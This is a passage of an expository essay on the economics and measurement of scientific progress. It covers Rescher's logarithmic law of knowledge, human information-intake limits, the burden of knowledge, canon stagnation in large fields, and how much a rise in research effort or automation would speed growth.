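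*Information theory and FOOM* estimates slower growth for important knowledge, based on citations, the discoveries that histories of science mention, and perceived social change. The essay estimates that important knowledge doubled every 50 to 100 years between 1600 and 1940, if it grew exponentially at all, which is close to the fourth root in the table. People who accept the same history could therefore disagree about whether knowledge grows linearly or by a constant percentage only because they set different standards.

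### What a sudden rise in information would do

If information grows exponentially and the logarithmic law holds, knowledge grows linearly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Nicholas Rescher* gives this as a corollary of the law. If information starts at *I*₀ and grows at a yearly rate *g*, then after *t* years it is *I*₀ × (1 + *g*)^*t*. Its logarithm is log *I*₀ + *t* × log(1 + *g*), which rises by the same amount every year.

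At 4.1% a year, information takes about 57 years to grow tenfold, and in that time knowledge gains one unit. If automated laboratories and archives suddenly made ten times as much information available, knowledge would gain one unit at once, equal to 57 years of ordinary progress. If information then went on growing at 4.1%, the next unit would take another 57 years, so the field would stay 57 years ahead of its old path.

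A more realistic assumption is that automation would multiply the yearly output of information rather than the accumulated stock. If yearly output rose tenfold and then kept growing at 4.1%, the stock after ten years would be about four times what it would otherwise have been. The field would make about 44 years of ordinary progress in the first decade, 20 in the second and 15 in the third, with the pace falling towards the old one. The field's total lead over its old path would again approach 57 years.

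Under the law, only faster growth of information can permanently raise the pace at which knowledge grows. Doubling information's growth rate would roughly double that pace for as long as the faster growth continued.

Rescher was more concerned about a slowdown. He expected society to eventually stop increasing its spending on science, and the yearly output of information to level off. The stock of information would then grow linearly, and knowledge would grow only as the logarithm of time. In the example above, if yearly output stopped rising, the next unit of knowledge would take about 220 years and the one after that about 2,200. The literature kept growing exponentially through 2018, so this prediction has not really been tested.

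The example also requires the added information to be new. If *I* in Rescher's formula were simply a count of text, printing nine more copies of every paper would produce 57 years of progress. Automated systems that mostly restated existing findings would increase the number of documents without adding much to *I*.

### How many distinctions can data support?

*Information theory and FOOM* offers a different argument for the logarithm. It treats important knowledge as the number of distinctions people can make, such as whether a substance conducts electricity or whether an animal lays eggs. Ten independent yes-or-no distinctions divide things into 1,024 classes, and twenty divide them into about a million. To have one example of every class, a data set must double for each additional distinction. The number of distinctions therefore grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, if the distinctions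 are independent and equally likely and the data are random.

But researchers seldom need an example of every class. A study of 1,000 patients can record a hundred characteristics and compare sick and healthy people on each one, even though those characteristics combine into far more classes than there are patients. Researchers would need examples of every class only if the characteristics interacted in complicated ways.

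Researchers also do not usually collect data at random. In Twenty Questions, each well-chosen question rules out half the remaining possibilities, so twenty answers can identify one object among a million. Rescher uses this game to support his law, counting descriptors as knowledge and possible descriptions as information. But the player has recorded only twenty answers, and knowledge has grown in direct proportion to those. Both calculations are correct, but knowledge grows logarithmically only if possibilities that nobody has observed count as information.

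A simpler explanation for logarithmic growth is that the data may be redundant. If a database consists of the digits 01 repeated a million times, a short rule and the number of repetitions describe it completely, and the number of digits in that count grows with the logarithm of the database's length. Knowledge would then grow logarithmically with the raw data but in proportion to the non-redundant data. The essay suggests that DNA sequences may be roughly like this. Its author guesses that scientific knowledge is less redundant, and concludes that important knowledge grows faster than the logarithm of information but more slowly than information itself.

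Redundancy doesn't have to produce a logarithm either. Rescher gives the example of a damaged manuscript in which 70% of the letters are enough to reconstruct the phrases, 70% of the phrases to reconstruct the sentences, and 70% of the sentences to understand the text. About a third of the letters would carry the whole message. But a manuscript ten times as long would need ten times as many legible letters, so the example supports a constant share.

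If redundancy is the main reason knowledge grows slowly, researchers could exceed the historical rate by using automation to avoid repeating work and to choose observations that rule out more possibilities. Each additional paper would then add more knowledge than it does now.

### Problems that vary widely in difficulty

In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt derived a logarithmic law from a theory about research problems. He had already argued that the expected benefit of working on a single problem of unknown difficulty should often grow with the logarithm of the resources put into it. In the essay, he extends this to fields with many different problems, where the resources needed vary by several orders of magnitude and the benefits vary less. If researchers start with the problems that offer the most benefit for the resources they need, the returns should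 be roughly logarithmic over a reasonable range.

Suppose a field has ten problems that each take one year of a researcher's time, ten that take 10 years, ten that take 100 and ten that take 1,000. Researchers who start with the easiest will have solved ten problems after a total of 10 years of work, twenty after 110, thirty after 1,110 and all forty after 11,110. Each roughly tenfold increase in total work yields ten more solutions.

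The logarithmic law depends on having about the same number of problems at each level of difficulty. If each level instead had ten times as many problems as the one below, researchers would solve 10 problems after 10 years of work, 110 after 1,010 and 1,110 after 101,010. A hundredfold rise in effort would yield roughly ten times as many solutions, which is a square-root law. The argument shows how a logarithm could arise, but it can't establish that real fields follow one, because nobody has a list of undiscovered problems and the work each would take. Cotton-Barratt himself expects the logarithmic law to fail at the beginning of a field, when returns may be higher, and at the end, when they may be lower.

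Cotton-Barratt arrived at the prediction before he learned of Rescher's work, which gives it some independent weight. Rescher, by contrast, inferred his law from the observation that major discoveries were arriving at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially, so that history can't also serve as a separate test of the law. Cotton-Barratt's examples include drug approvals in the United States, which have grown roughly linearly despite exponentially rising resources. He acknowledges that this may have causes other than the exhaustion of easy problems.

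In another of his examples, spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and the research adds six months of healthy life expectancy per decade. If returns are logarithmic, each 3% increase in total resources adds 0.6 months. A one-off tenfold increase would then add just under four years of healthy life, a large benefit but only as much as about 78 years of ordinary progress would bring.

Discoveries can grow linearly while what people can do with them grows exponentially. Cotton-Barratt assumes that independent breakthroughs in production multiply each other's effects, so two that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. A steady stream of breakthroughs then makes costs fall exponentially, and he suggests that Moore's law for computer chips works this way. Crop yields show a similar pattern. According to Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), soybean yields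 kept rising by about 1% a year while crop research increased between 6-fold and 24-fold. That growth could be called linear if measured in discoveries, or exponential if measured in tonnes per hectare.

Cotton-Barratt's law concerns resources, whereas Rescher's concerns information. Rescher assumes that the two grow roughly in proportion, but automation could change that proportion by reducing the resources that research needs. In the example with ten problems at each level, a machine that cut the resources needed for every problem to a tenth would bring a one-off gain of one level. If a machine instead helped more with hard problems than with easy ones, and so reduced the gap between levels from a factor of 10 to a factor of about 3, effort that grew by 4.1% a year would reach a new level about every 29 years instead of every 57. The pace would stay higher for as long as the machine kept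 that advantage on harder and harder problems.

### Tests on the history of science

Rescher supported the law with several indicators of major progress, including the size of encyclopaedias and the numbers of Nobel Prizes, academy memberships and recognised branches of science. Most of these are poor tests. The Nobel committees award at most one prize in each field per year, so the total would rise in a straight line even if discoveries doubled every decade. Academies often limit new memberships, and publishers limit the length of encyclopaedias.

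The number of specialities has no such limit, and it grew quickly. Rescher reports that the US National Science Foundation's register of scientists divided physics into 90 specialities in 1954 and 210 in 1970, which is growth of 5.4% a year, about as fast as the scientific literature. A logarithm would rise only slightly in 16 years, so these figures may be evidence against the law. But two dates cannot establish the shape of a curve, and administrators may have just drawn finer divisions.

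Wagner-Döbler tested Rescher's principle more carefully by comparing the number of people who worked in 19th-century mathematics and physics with the number of first-rate contributors in each discipline. The data generally supported the principle, with higher quality levels growing more slowly, but a square-root law fitted better in the disciplines' early phases. This matches Cotton-Barratt's expectation that young fields bring higher returns, and it would follow from his model if young fields had many more moderately difficult problems than easy ones.

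The ratio between growth in the logarithm of manpower and growth in first-rate contributors also fluctuated strongly, whereas a smooth law implies a steady ratio. Wagner-Döbler took this as evidence that scientific progress is cyclical. If so, a logarithm might describe a century fairly well but be of little use for predicting the next decade, and a burst of discoveries after a new technology arrives could be an ordinary upswing in the cycle.

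Physics and mathematics did not differ in this respect. This weakens the explanation based on instruments, because 19th-century mathematicians did not need increasingly expensive equipment to prove theorems. A more general cause, such as the exhaustion of easier problems, fits the comparison better.

When Wagner-Döbler instead counted new formulas, theorems and axioms, he found constant or increasing returns. He therefore suggested reading Rescher's principle as a description of scientific "mass production". Theorems are part of mathematical knowledge, and people can rely on a minor theorem as safely as on a famous one. If every proved theorem counts, 19th-century mathematics did not have diminishing returns. The logarithmic relationship holds for the number of first-rate contributors, and Cotton-Barratt questions how well that number represents progress. Two mathematicians can each count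 as one first-rate contributor even if one made a single major discovery and the other made ten.

### Cognitive extent

Milojević, in *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science and how it has changed*, measures the range of ideas in science by counting distinct phrases in the English titles of journal articles, so nobody has to judge which results are important. Software extracts phrases that name concepts, such as "scanning tunnelling microscopy", and leaves out general words such as "study". It then takes a sample of 10,000 phrases, from about 3,000 articles, and counts how many are different. A sample with 8,000 distinct phrases covers a wider range of ideas than one with 5,000. Because every sample is the same size, publishing more papers about the same subjects does not raise the score.

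In an earlier study (2015), Milojević found that the number of papers in physics, astronomy and biomedicine grew exponentially while cognitive extent grew linearly. The study covered 1900 to 2010, except in biomedicine, where coverage began in 1945. It also found that papers by smaller teams covered a wider range of concepts. The later analysis extends the method to the whole Web of Science from 1900 to 2020 and again finds linear growth over the long run. Cognitive extent grew fastest in 1945–51 and in 1958–65, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. From 2004 to 2020 its growth slowed, and in some years it stagnated, even though the number of papers kept doubling about every 15 years.

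Cognitive extent was still expanding in physics, astronomy and biology, and expanding more slowly in mathematics, computer science, psychology and the social sciences. It appeared to be stagnating in chemistry, engineering, agriculture and the earth sciences, and in medicine it had contracted since around 2009. The number of papers a country publishes is also a poor guide to the range of concepts they cover. China published more papers than any other country in 2019, but a sample of its papers covered fewer concepts than samples from the United States, Germany or France.

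Exponential growth in papers accompanies linear growth in measured concepts, which seems to support Rescher, but the score can never exceed 10,000 because the sample contains only 10,000 phrases. Suppose a field uses 5,000 phrases, all equally common. A sample would contain about 4,300 different ones. If the field's vocabulary then grew exponentially, successive doublings would raise the score to about 6,300, 7,900, 8,800 and 9,400. In practice some phrases are far more common than others, so the real curve would have a different shape, but a slowdown in cognitive extent still doesn't necessarily mean a slowdown in the number of concepts. The ceiling can't explain why medicine contracted, though, and it affects comparisons between fields less than comparisons over long periods.

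It is also unclear whether cognitive extent measures the stock of knowledge or the rate at which people add to it. Each year's sample is independent, so a concept that everyone accepts and nobody studies any more disappears from the score. Milojević compares science to a ladder and treats cognitive extent as an indicator of how fast researchers add rungs. On that interpretation, linear growth in cognitive extent means that knowledge grows by more each year, and the stagnation since 2004 would mean that knowledge kept growing at a constant pace.

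Titles can also miss progress within an established subject. A trial that settles whether a common drug works may have much the same title as ten earlier inconclusive trials, while a fashionable new name for an old technique raises the score. Milojević notes that concentrating on existing problems may solve them sooner but could slow later progress if fewer new ideas appear. Progress on the diseases researchers chose to study could therefore have sped up even as medicine's range narrowed after 2009.

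### Important and disruptive papers

Other researchers have tried to count only the important papers, including the economists Holub, Tappeiner and Eberharter in *The Iron Law of Important Articles* (1991), which Rescher cites in his chapter on quality. Any such count depends on the definition of importance. If important papers are the most-cited 1%, they are always the same share of the literature, but if they are all the papers with more than 100 citations, their number can rise just because later authors write more papers with longer reference lists.

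A newer approach measures whether a paper displaces earlier work. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) uses an index from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without citing the older works in its reference list, and low if they usually cite both. The average score fell substantially between 1945 and 2010, but the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed fairly constant. Their accumulated total would therefore have grown linearly while the literature grew exponentially, which is close to Rescher's description of first-rate discoveries.

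Missing data may explain much of the fall in the average. If a database lacks a paper's references, it cannot show later authors citing them, so the paper receives the highest possible score as soon as anyone cites it. Such gaps are more common for older papers. Holst and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science* that papers with missing references account for most of the reported decline. Longer reference lists can also lower a paper's score, because later authors are then more likely to cite at least one of the same works. And a result can be valuable without displacing anything, as the observation of the Higgs boson was.

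Counts of important work are also less reliable for recent discoveries. A commenter on *Information theory and FOOM* pointed out that people often recognise a discovery's importance only decades later, when its applications become widespread, but then credit it to the year it was made. The most recent decades therefore always seem to have produced too little. Another commenter replied that a flaw in the argument for a slowdown does not prove that there was no slowdown. The delay should hardly affect Wagner-Döbler's results, since historians had a century to decide which 19th-century mathematicians mattered, but counts of important discoveries from the 2010s and 2020s will probably keep rising for decades.

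## How much new knowledge can people absorb?

There is strong evidence that one person can take in new information only slowly. A community can absorb far more because its members divide the work, and researchers have not found a fixed limit on the total. But as a field grows, its members have less knowledge in common, and new ideas seem to spread less easily among them.

### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They estimate the rate for a task from how many different actions a person could have chosen in a given time and how predictable the choice was.

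A fast typist, for example, copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. The estimate counts only choices that change the outcome of the task (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, 2026), so it ignores how hard typists strike the keys.

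People also take in information slowly when they are only memorising it, so slow fingers do not seem to explain the low rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Memory champions take in about 18 bits a second when they memorise the order of a shuffled pack of cards, and about 5 when they memorise binary digits.

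Rates in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 to 50 bits a second, with reading at 28 to 45. Some of the variation comes from what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) gives speech a rate of about 39 bits a second at the level of sounds but only about 13 at the level of words. These differences matter little to Zheng and Meister, who want to explain why people use so little of the billion or so bits their senses gather each second, but the difference between 10 and 45 bits a second is large for someone with a pile of papers to read.

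Zheng and Meister consider several objections. People with photographic memories would break the limit, but they would also win every memory contest, and the actual champions don't come close. One artist is famous for drawing whole cities after a helicopter flight of about 45 minutes. Even if he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he would have taken in only about 4 bits a second.

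A more serious objection comes from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), they argue that the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of the body, which carries most of the information a person handles. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei nevertheless called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight". The exception might matter for a surgeon's manual skill, but following a proof or judging an experiment is deliberate thought.

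At 10 bits a second for 16 waking hours a day, a person would take in about 17 billion bits over 80 years, or 2.1 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister assume no sleep and a life of 100 years, and still get less than 4 gigabytes. They estimate that the brain's connections could store at most about 50 terabytes, so people should run out of time to learn long before they fill that storage.

This limit applies to information, and the amount of knowledge gained from each bit can vary. The result of a well-designed trial may be a single bit, whether a drug works, while a page of random digits contains thousands of bits and teaches the reader nothing useful. Someone who already knows a subject can also predict more of what a paper will say, so they should be able to read it faster.

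### How much scientists read

Scientists seem to have reached a practical limit on how much they read, well below the biological limit. *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use* (Tenopir, King and colleagues, 2015) compared a 2012 survey of academics at five American universities with similar surveys going back to 1977. An article counted as read only if the respondent had gone beyond the abstract into the main text. The table gives the averages for scientists and social scientists, and the last column is the product of the two figures.

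| Survey | Articles read per year | Minutes per article | Hours of reading per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 150 | 48 | 120 |
| 2005 | 281 | 31 | 145 |
| 2012 | 264 | 31 | 136 |

Between 1977 and 2012, the number of articles academics read rose by 76%, but the total time they spent on them rose by only 13%, so they read more mainly by spending less time on each article. Tenopir and colleagues suggest that half an hour may be close to the minimum for reading an article productively. Zheng and Meister's figures are consistent with this. An 8,000-word paper has about 40,000 characters, and at 1 bit a character and 28 to 45 bits a second, just reading the words takes 15 to 24 minutes.

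It is less certain that the number of articles read has stopped rising. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Scientists Reading Less* (2014), Phil Davis reported that Tenopir had reanalysed the data and found no statistically significant difference between 2005 and 2012. He argued that the figures were consistent with a continuing upward trend and that only another survey could settle the matter. *Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles* (Tenopir, Christian and Kaufman, 2019) later reported an average of almost 20 articles a month in 2018, or about 240 a year. That fits a plateau better than a rise, although this survey was international and the earlier ones covered only American academics.

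All these figures are rough. Fewer than 8% of the academics approached in 2012 responded, and they had to estimate their own reading. The meaning of "reading" may have changed too. A commenter on Davis's article reported that researchers interviewed in 2002 said they regularly read two or three journals, while those interviewed in 2012 said eight to ten, but many of the 2012 group meant that they read the emailed table of contents.

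Even if the rise from 1977 to 2012 is accurate, it was only 1.6% a year. Bornmann and colleagues found that the scientific literature grew by about 5% a year over the same period. If yearly output grew that fast, the share of new papers that an average academic read fell by more than two-thirds. Such slow growth in reading is close to the constant intake that one version of the fixed-rate claim assumes.

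But 136 hours a year is only about two and a half hours a week. Academics could read several times as much if they taught, wrote and applied for grants less, so the surveys mostly measure how they choose to divide their time. They could also choose better articles, since 74% of respondents in 2012 already knew the information in the last one they had read, although some of them were deliberately rereading it.

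Good automated tools could let people learn more from each hour of reading without reading any faster. The publisher Elsevier reported in *Researcher of the Future* (2025) that 61% of the more than 3,000 researchers surveyed used AI tools to find and summarise the latest research. Tenopir and colleagues thought that the trend towards reading more articles in less time could not last unless "reading" came to include reading by machines.

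### The burden of knowledge

Researchers usually have to learn much of what others have discovered before they can add to it. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Jones (2008) argues that this becomes harder as knowledge accumulates. The owner of a machine can give it to someone else, but everyone is born with almost no knowledge and absorbs it at a limited rate.

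People can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for original work, or by learning a narrower subject and relying on colleagues for the rest. For example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the architecture of the microprocessor but did not know how to turn it into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how.

Jones looked for both responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technological categories. Inventors' age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Solo inventors also became less likely to switch fields between patents, which Jones takes as a sign of specialisation. The age data are the least reliable, because Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those inventors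 were not a random sample.

Jones also compared fields, measuring how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields where this tree of citations was larger, inventors worked in bigger teams and specialised more, but they were no older at their first patent. Jones's explanation is that people would avoid a field that required many more years of study than another for the same income. Training therefore takes about as long in every field, and inventors in fields with more prior knowledge learn a narrower part of their subject.

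In Jones's model, each inventor contributes less as the burden grows, but the economy can keep growing at a steady rate as long as population growth supplies more inventors. His figures suggest that the burden is modest compared with the growth of research. If an inventor's productive career lasts 30 years, losing 0.66 years per decade reduces output per person by about 0.2% a year. If the number of people needed for each invention also rises by 35% over 24 years, output per person falls by a further 1.2% a year. By comparison, Anderla estimates that the number of scientists and technicians grew by about 4.7% a year for most of the 20th century. The burden would become much more serious if the number of researchers stopped growing.

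This calculation probably overstates the loss from teamwork, since larger teams may make better inventions. It also omits any loss from specialisation that team size does not reflect, such as ideas that nobody has because nobody knows both of the distant subjects they combine.

Mathematics shows similar trends. Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) followed 48,851 researchers who published in ten leading mathematics journals over 64 years. The average age at first publication in these journals rose, as did the number of co-authors and the number of references in single-author articles. A burden of knowledge would produce all of these changes. But increased competition for space in the journals would also raise the age at first publication, and reference lists can grow because databases make papers easier to find.

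In other work, Jones found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors made their major contributions rose by about six years over the 20th century. This evidence has attracted particular criticism. *The Burden of Knowledge and the Changing Landscape of Innovation* (2026) questions how well such data measure the burden of knowledge and considers other causes for the rise. For instance, universities might have lengthened degrees for reasons unrelated to how much students needed to know, or funders might have come to prefer established researchers.

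In Jones's patent data, the age at first patent rose among inventors in companies as well as in universities and government, so the habits of academic funders cannot be the whole explanation. Longer degrees could explain the whole rise, because companies hire people from universities. They would also explain why inventors start at a similar age in every field. But it is harder to see why longer degrees would make teams larger and inventors more specialised in fields with more accumulated knowledge. Teamwork and specialisation are therefore stronger evidence for the burden of knowledge than age is.

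Progress can also reduce what people have to learn. For centuries, astronomers had to master an elaborate system of circles upon circles to predict the positions of the planets. After Johannes Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses, their successors could learn a few short laws instead. On a smaller scale, a textbook chapter can replace hundreds of papers. People can also use knowledge without learning it, as when a biologist uses an electron microscope but could not build one.

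Textbooks, software and instruments all improved between 1975 and 1999, yet teams kept growing and inventors kept specialising, so the improvements did not fully compensate for the knowledge that had accumulated. A simplification as large as Kepler's might fully compensate within its own field, so that students could reach the frontier sooner than the previous generation did.

### What happens in very large fields

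When people divide a literature among themselves, they have less reading in common. Suppose every scientist in a field reads 264 of the year's papers, chosen at random. If the field publishes 1,000 papers a year, any two scientists will both have read about 70 of them. If it publishes 100,000, they will share fewer than one on average. Someone who read at 10 bits a second for all of those 80 years of waking hours could get through about 420,000 papers of 8,000 words, a little more than four years of that field's output.

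The papers that most scientists know tend to be the famous ones, not a random selection. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that the most-cited papers receive a larger share of citations as fields grow. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it produced 100,000. The share that went to the less-cited half fell from 44% to just over 20%.

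The list of leading papers also becomes more stable as a field grows. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each field's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order does not change. It was 0.25 in fields that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields that published 100,000. New papers in large fields were less likely to ever join the most-cited 0.1%. Those that did typically took less than a year, compared with about nine years in small fields, which suggests that papers in large fields seldom gain recognition gradually as one reader tells another.

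Chu and Evans propose two reasons. Overloaded readers and reviewers may judge a new paper by its relation to work they already know, which discourages authors from straying far from that work. New ideas may also compete for attention so intensely that none has time to spread. They compare this to grains of sand falling on a pile. When the grains fall slowly, one can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small slides interrupt one another.

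They also used the disruption index, which measures whether a paper displaces earlier work. The table shows their estimates for fields of different sizes. "Highly disruptive" papers are those in the top 5% on the index, and the last row multiplies the share of these papers by the size of the field.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers that score above zero | 49% | 27% | 13% |
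| Share that are highly disruptive | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Number that are highly disruptive | 88 | 360 | 600 |

On these figures, a field that publishes 100 times as many papers produces about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, compared with ten times as many under the square-root law. Chu and Evans warn that too many papers may slow fundamental progress. Their estimates suggest strongly diminishing returns to size, but not that a field would produce more disruptive work if it shrank. Missing references and longer reference lists can distort the index.

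Size may not be the cause of the pattern either. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans acknowledge that young fields may try many directions until they settle on a productive set of ideas, which then attracts more researchers. In that case, a stable canon would cause a field to grow. They found that size had an effect beyond the passage of time, and that even veteran scholars cited the famous papers more often as their fields grew. A field's maturity therefore explains less of the pattern, but they do not claim to have ruled it out.

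Another possibility is that most scientists work in communities much smaller than the subjects Chu and Evans studied. A field with 100,000 papers a year might consist of a hundred specialities of 1,000 papers each, where new ideas still spread gradually. Chu and Evans acknowledge this objection and say that testing it would require a finer classification of papers.

Some discoveries spread quickly even in very large fields. The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) cites CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, and deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Its author finds Chu and Evans's argument plausible for new theories but expects an exception for tools that a small laboratory can test itself. If so, the difficulty is partly in judging new ideas, and better ways of testing them would help more than faster reading.

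If people retreat into specialities, ideas also have to cross between them. X-ray crystallography, for example, came from physics but helped biologists discover the structure of DNA. Berkes and Gaetani (2026), in *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, tracked new concepts in the biomedical literature and compared the abstracts of papers that introduced each concept with those of papers that later used it. Concepts from 2009 spread about half a standard deviation less widely than concepts from 1980. Articles had not become more alike in general, so the decline was not simply due to a narrower range of subjects.

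Berkes and Gaetani attribute much of the decline to technical language. Authors who write plainly can reach people in distant fields, but they lose precision that their closest colleagues need. This loss matters more when an idea builds on a lot of earlier work, so authors write more technically as knowledge accumulates. The data support each step, although the researchers had to measure the depth of knowledge behind a concept indirectly, by how specialised its authors were. In their model, technical writing slows the growth of knowledge, and giving scientists more reason to write for outsiders speeds it up.

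A community's limit differs from an individual's. A community can read and learn more in total as it gains members, but its ability to judge new ideas and combine them across specialities seems to grow more slowly. The economist Martin Weitzman built a growth model in which ideas are plentiful and the capacity to process them is scarce. Evidence from large fields suggests diminishing returns but does not establish a maximum rate.

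### Which limits machines would escape

Machines already exceed the human brain's limit of about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister note that when programs play the computer game StarCraft against people, the organisers have to slow the programs to a human rate of action. Machines can also read far more than people. According to figures from the AI researcher Yann LeCun in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, the largest collections of text used to train language models contain about 20 terabytes. At 1 bit a character and 10 bits a second, a person would need about 1,200 lifetimes to read that much, though this compares amounts of information rather than knowledge.

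Automation would also lighten the burden of knowledge. Each new generation of scientists must learn its subject from the beginning, but once developers have trained a model, they can copy it at little cost. A single model can also cover many specialities, and it could consider every new paper in a field of 100,000 papers, famous or not. Experiments to determine which ideas are right would still take time, however, and a model that cited only well-known work would reinforce the canon.

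Machines could add to knowledge faster than people can absorb it. Some engineers, including Elon Musk, hope to overcome human slowness with brain implants, which Musk's company Neuralink develops. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, Musk's brain would communicate at about 10 bits a second, which a telephone could already handle. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist not involved in their study, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around the limit.

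## When does growth speed up, and when does it only continue?

Whether growth speeds up depends on how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Economists describe this effect with a single equation, and most of their recent estimates imply that research effort has to keep growing just to hold the growth rate steady. Machines that do research could change that, because better ideas would then increase research effort as well as output.

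### The idea production function

Economists call the equation the idea production function. In its usual form, the number of new ideas per year is

*α* × *S* × *A*^*φ*

where *S* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of existing ideas, and *α* is a constant. If the power *φ* is positive, old ideas help researchers find new ones, as the electron microscope helped biologists. If it is negative, earlier researchers have made discovery harder by using up the easy ideas.

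Economists usually measure the stock of ideas by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. This measure covers ideas that improve production but leaves out most others, such as the observation of the Higgs boson.

With a constant number of researchers, the stock of ideas grows at a rising percentage rate only if the power on that stock is above one. A power between zero and one isn't enough. Suppose the stock doubles. With a power of 0.5, researchers find 41% more ideas each year, but the stock is twice as large, so its growth rate falls by 29%. With a power of one, the yearly flow doubles along with the stock, so the same number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth forever, as in Paul Romer's influential 1990 growth model. With a power of 1.5, the yearly flow becomes 2.8 times as large and the growth rate rises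 by 41%.

In that last case, a stock that starts out growing by 2% a year doubles after 29 years, again after another 21, and again after another 15. The formula gives an infinite stock after 100 years. A real stock can't become infinite, so shortages of energy, materials or something else outside the equation would have to stop the process first.

When the power is below one, growth lasts only as long as effort keeps growing. The long-run growth rate of ideas is then the growth rate of effort divided by *β*, where *β* is 1 − *φ* and measures how quickly further percentage gains get harder. If *β* is 2 and effort grows by 4% a year, ideas grow by 2% a year. If effort stops growing, researchers keep finding new ideas, but the growth rate falls towards zero. The economist Charles Jones proposed this version in 1995, because the number of researchers had risen enormously without raising economic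 growth. (The work on the burden of knowledge is by a different economist, Benjamin Jones.)

### What a tenfold rise in research effort would do

The best-known estimates of *β* come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of productivity divided by research effort. They measured effort as the number of highly educated workers that American spending on research, software and other intellectual products could have hired. In their 2017 working paper, they found that effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

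According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the published estimate of *β* for the whole economy is 3.1, which makes *φ* −2.1. After productivity has doubled, each further percentage gain takes about 8.6 times as much effort. The working paper's estimate was 3.4, and Bloom and colleagues (2019) get 2.5 or 2.6 in their *Online Appendix* when they adjust research spending for wages in other ways.

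The table compares two changes, using 3.1. Before either change, effort grows by 4.3% a year, its average since the 1930s, so productivity grows by 1.4% a year. In the first case, effort rises tenfold overnight and then keeps growing by 4.3% a year. In the second, effort doesn't jump but grows by 8.6% a year from then on. The lead is how far productivity has risen above its old path.

| Years after the change | Tenfold rise: growth rate | Tenfold rise: lead | Faster growth of effort: growth rate | Faster growth of effort: lead |
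|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9% | 0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 58% | 1.9% | 3% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 80% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 103% | 2.7% | 61% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 109% | 2.8% | 220% |

The tenfold rise gives a one-off gain. It eventually makes productivity about 2.1 times what it would have been, a lead of 54 years, which is close to the 57 years that the logarithmic law gave for a tenfold rise in information. Faster growth of effort brings almost nothing at first and takes about 68 years to produce a larger lead than the tenfold rise, but it doubles the growth rate for as long as effort keeps growing at 8.6%. Even then, growth moves to a higher steady rate and does not keep accelerating.

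These results do not depend heavily on the estimate of *β*. The tenfold rise would make productivity 2.5 times as high if *β* were 2.5, and about twice as high if *β* were 3.4. The 54-year lead is the same either way, because it depends only on how fast effort was already growing.

Individual technologies can be very different from the whole economy. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues estimate a *β* of only 0.2, so ten times the research effort would eventually multiply the number of transistors on a chip by 100,000. But the number of transistors was already growing by 35% a year, so the extra effort would put chips about 33 years ahead of that trend. Chips improved quickly because research on them grew quickly and ran into only mild diminishing returns. Even so, doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

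Charles Jones argues that American growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years, partly because education and the share of resources devoted to research have been rising. Neither can rise without limit, so growth could slow markedly unless countries find many more talented researchers or machines start to replace them.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

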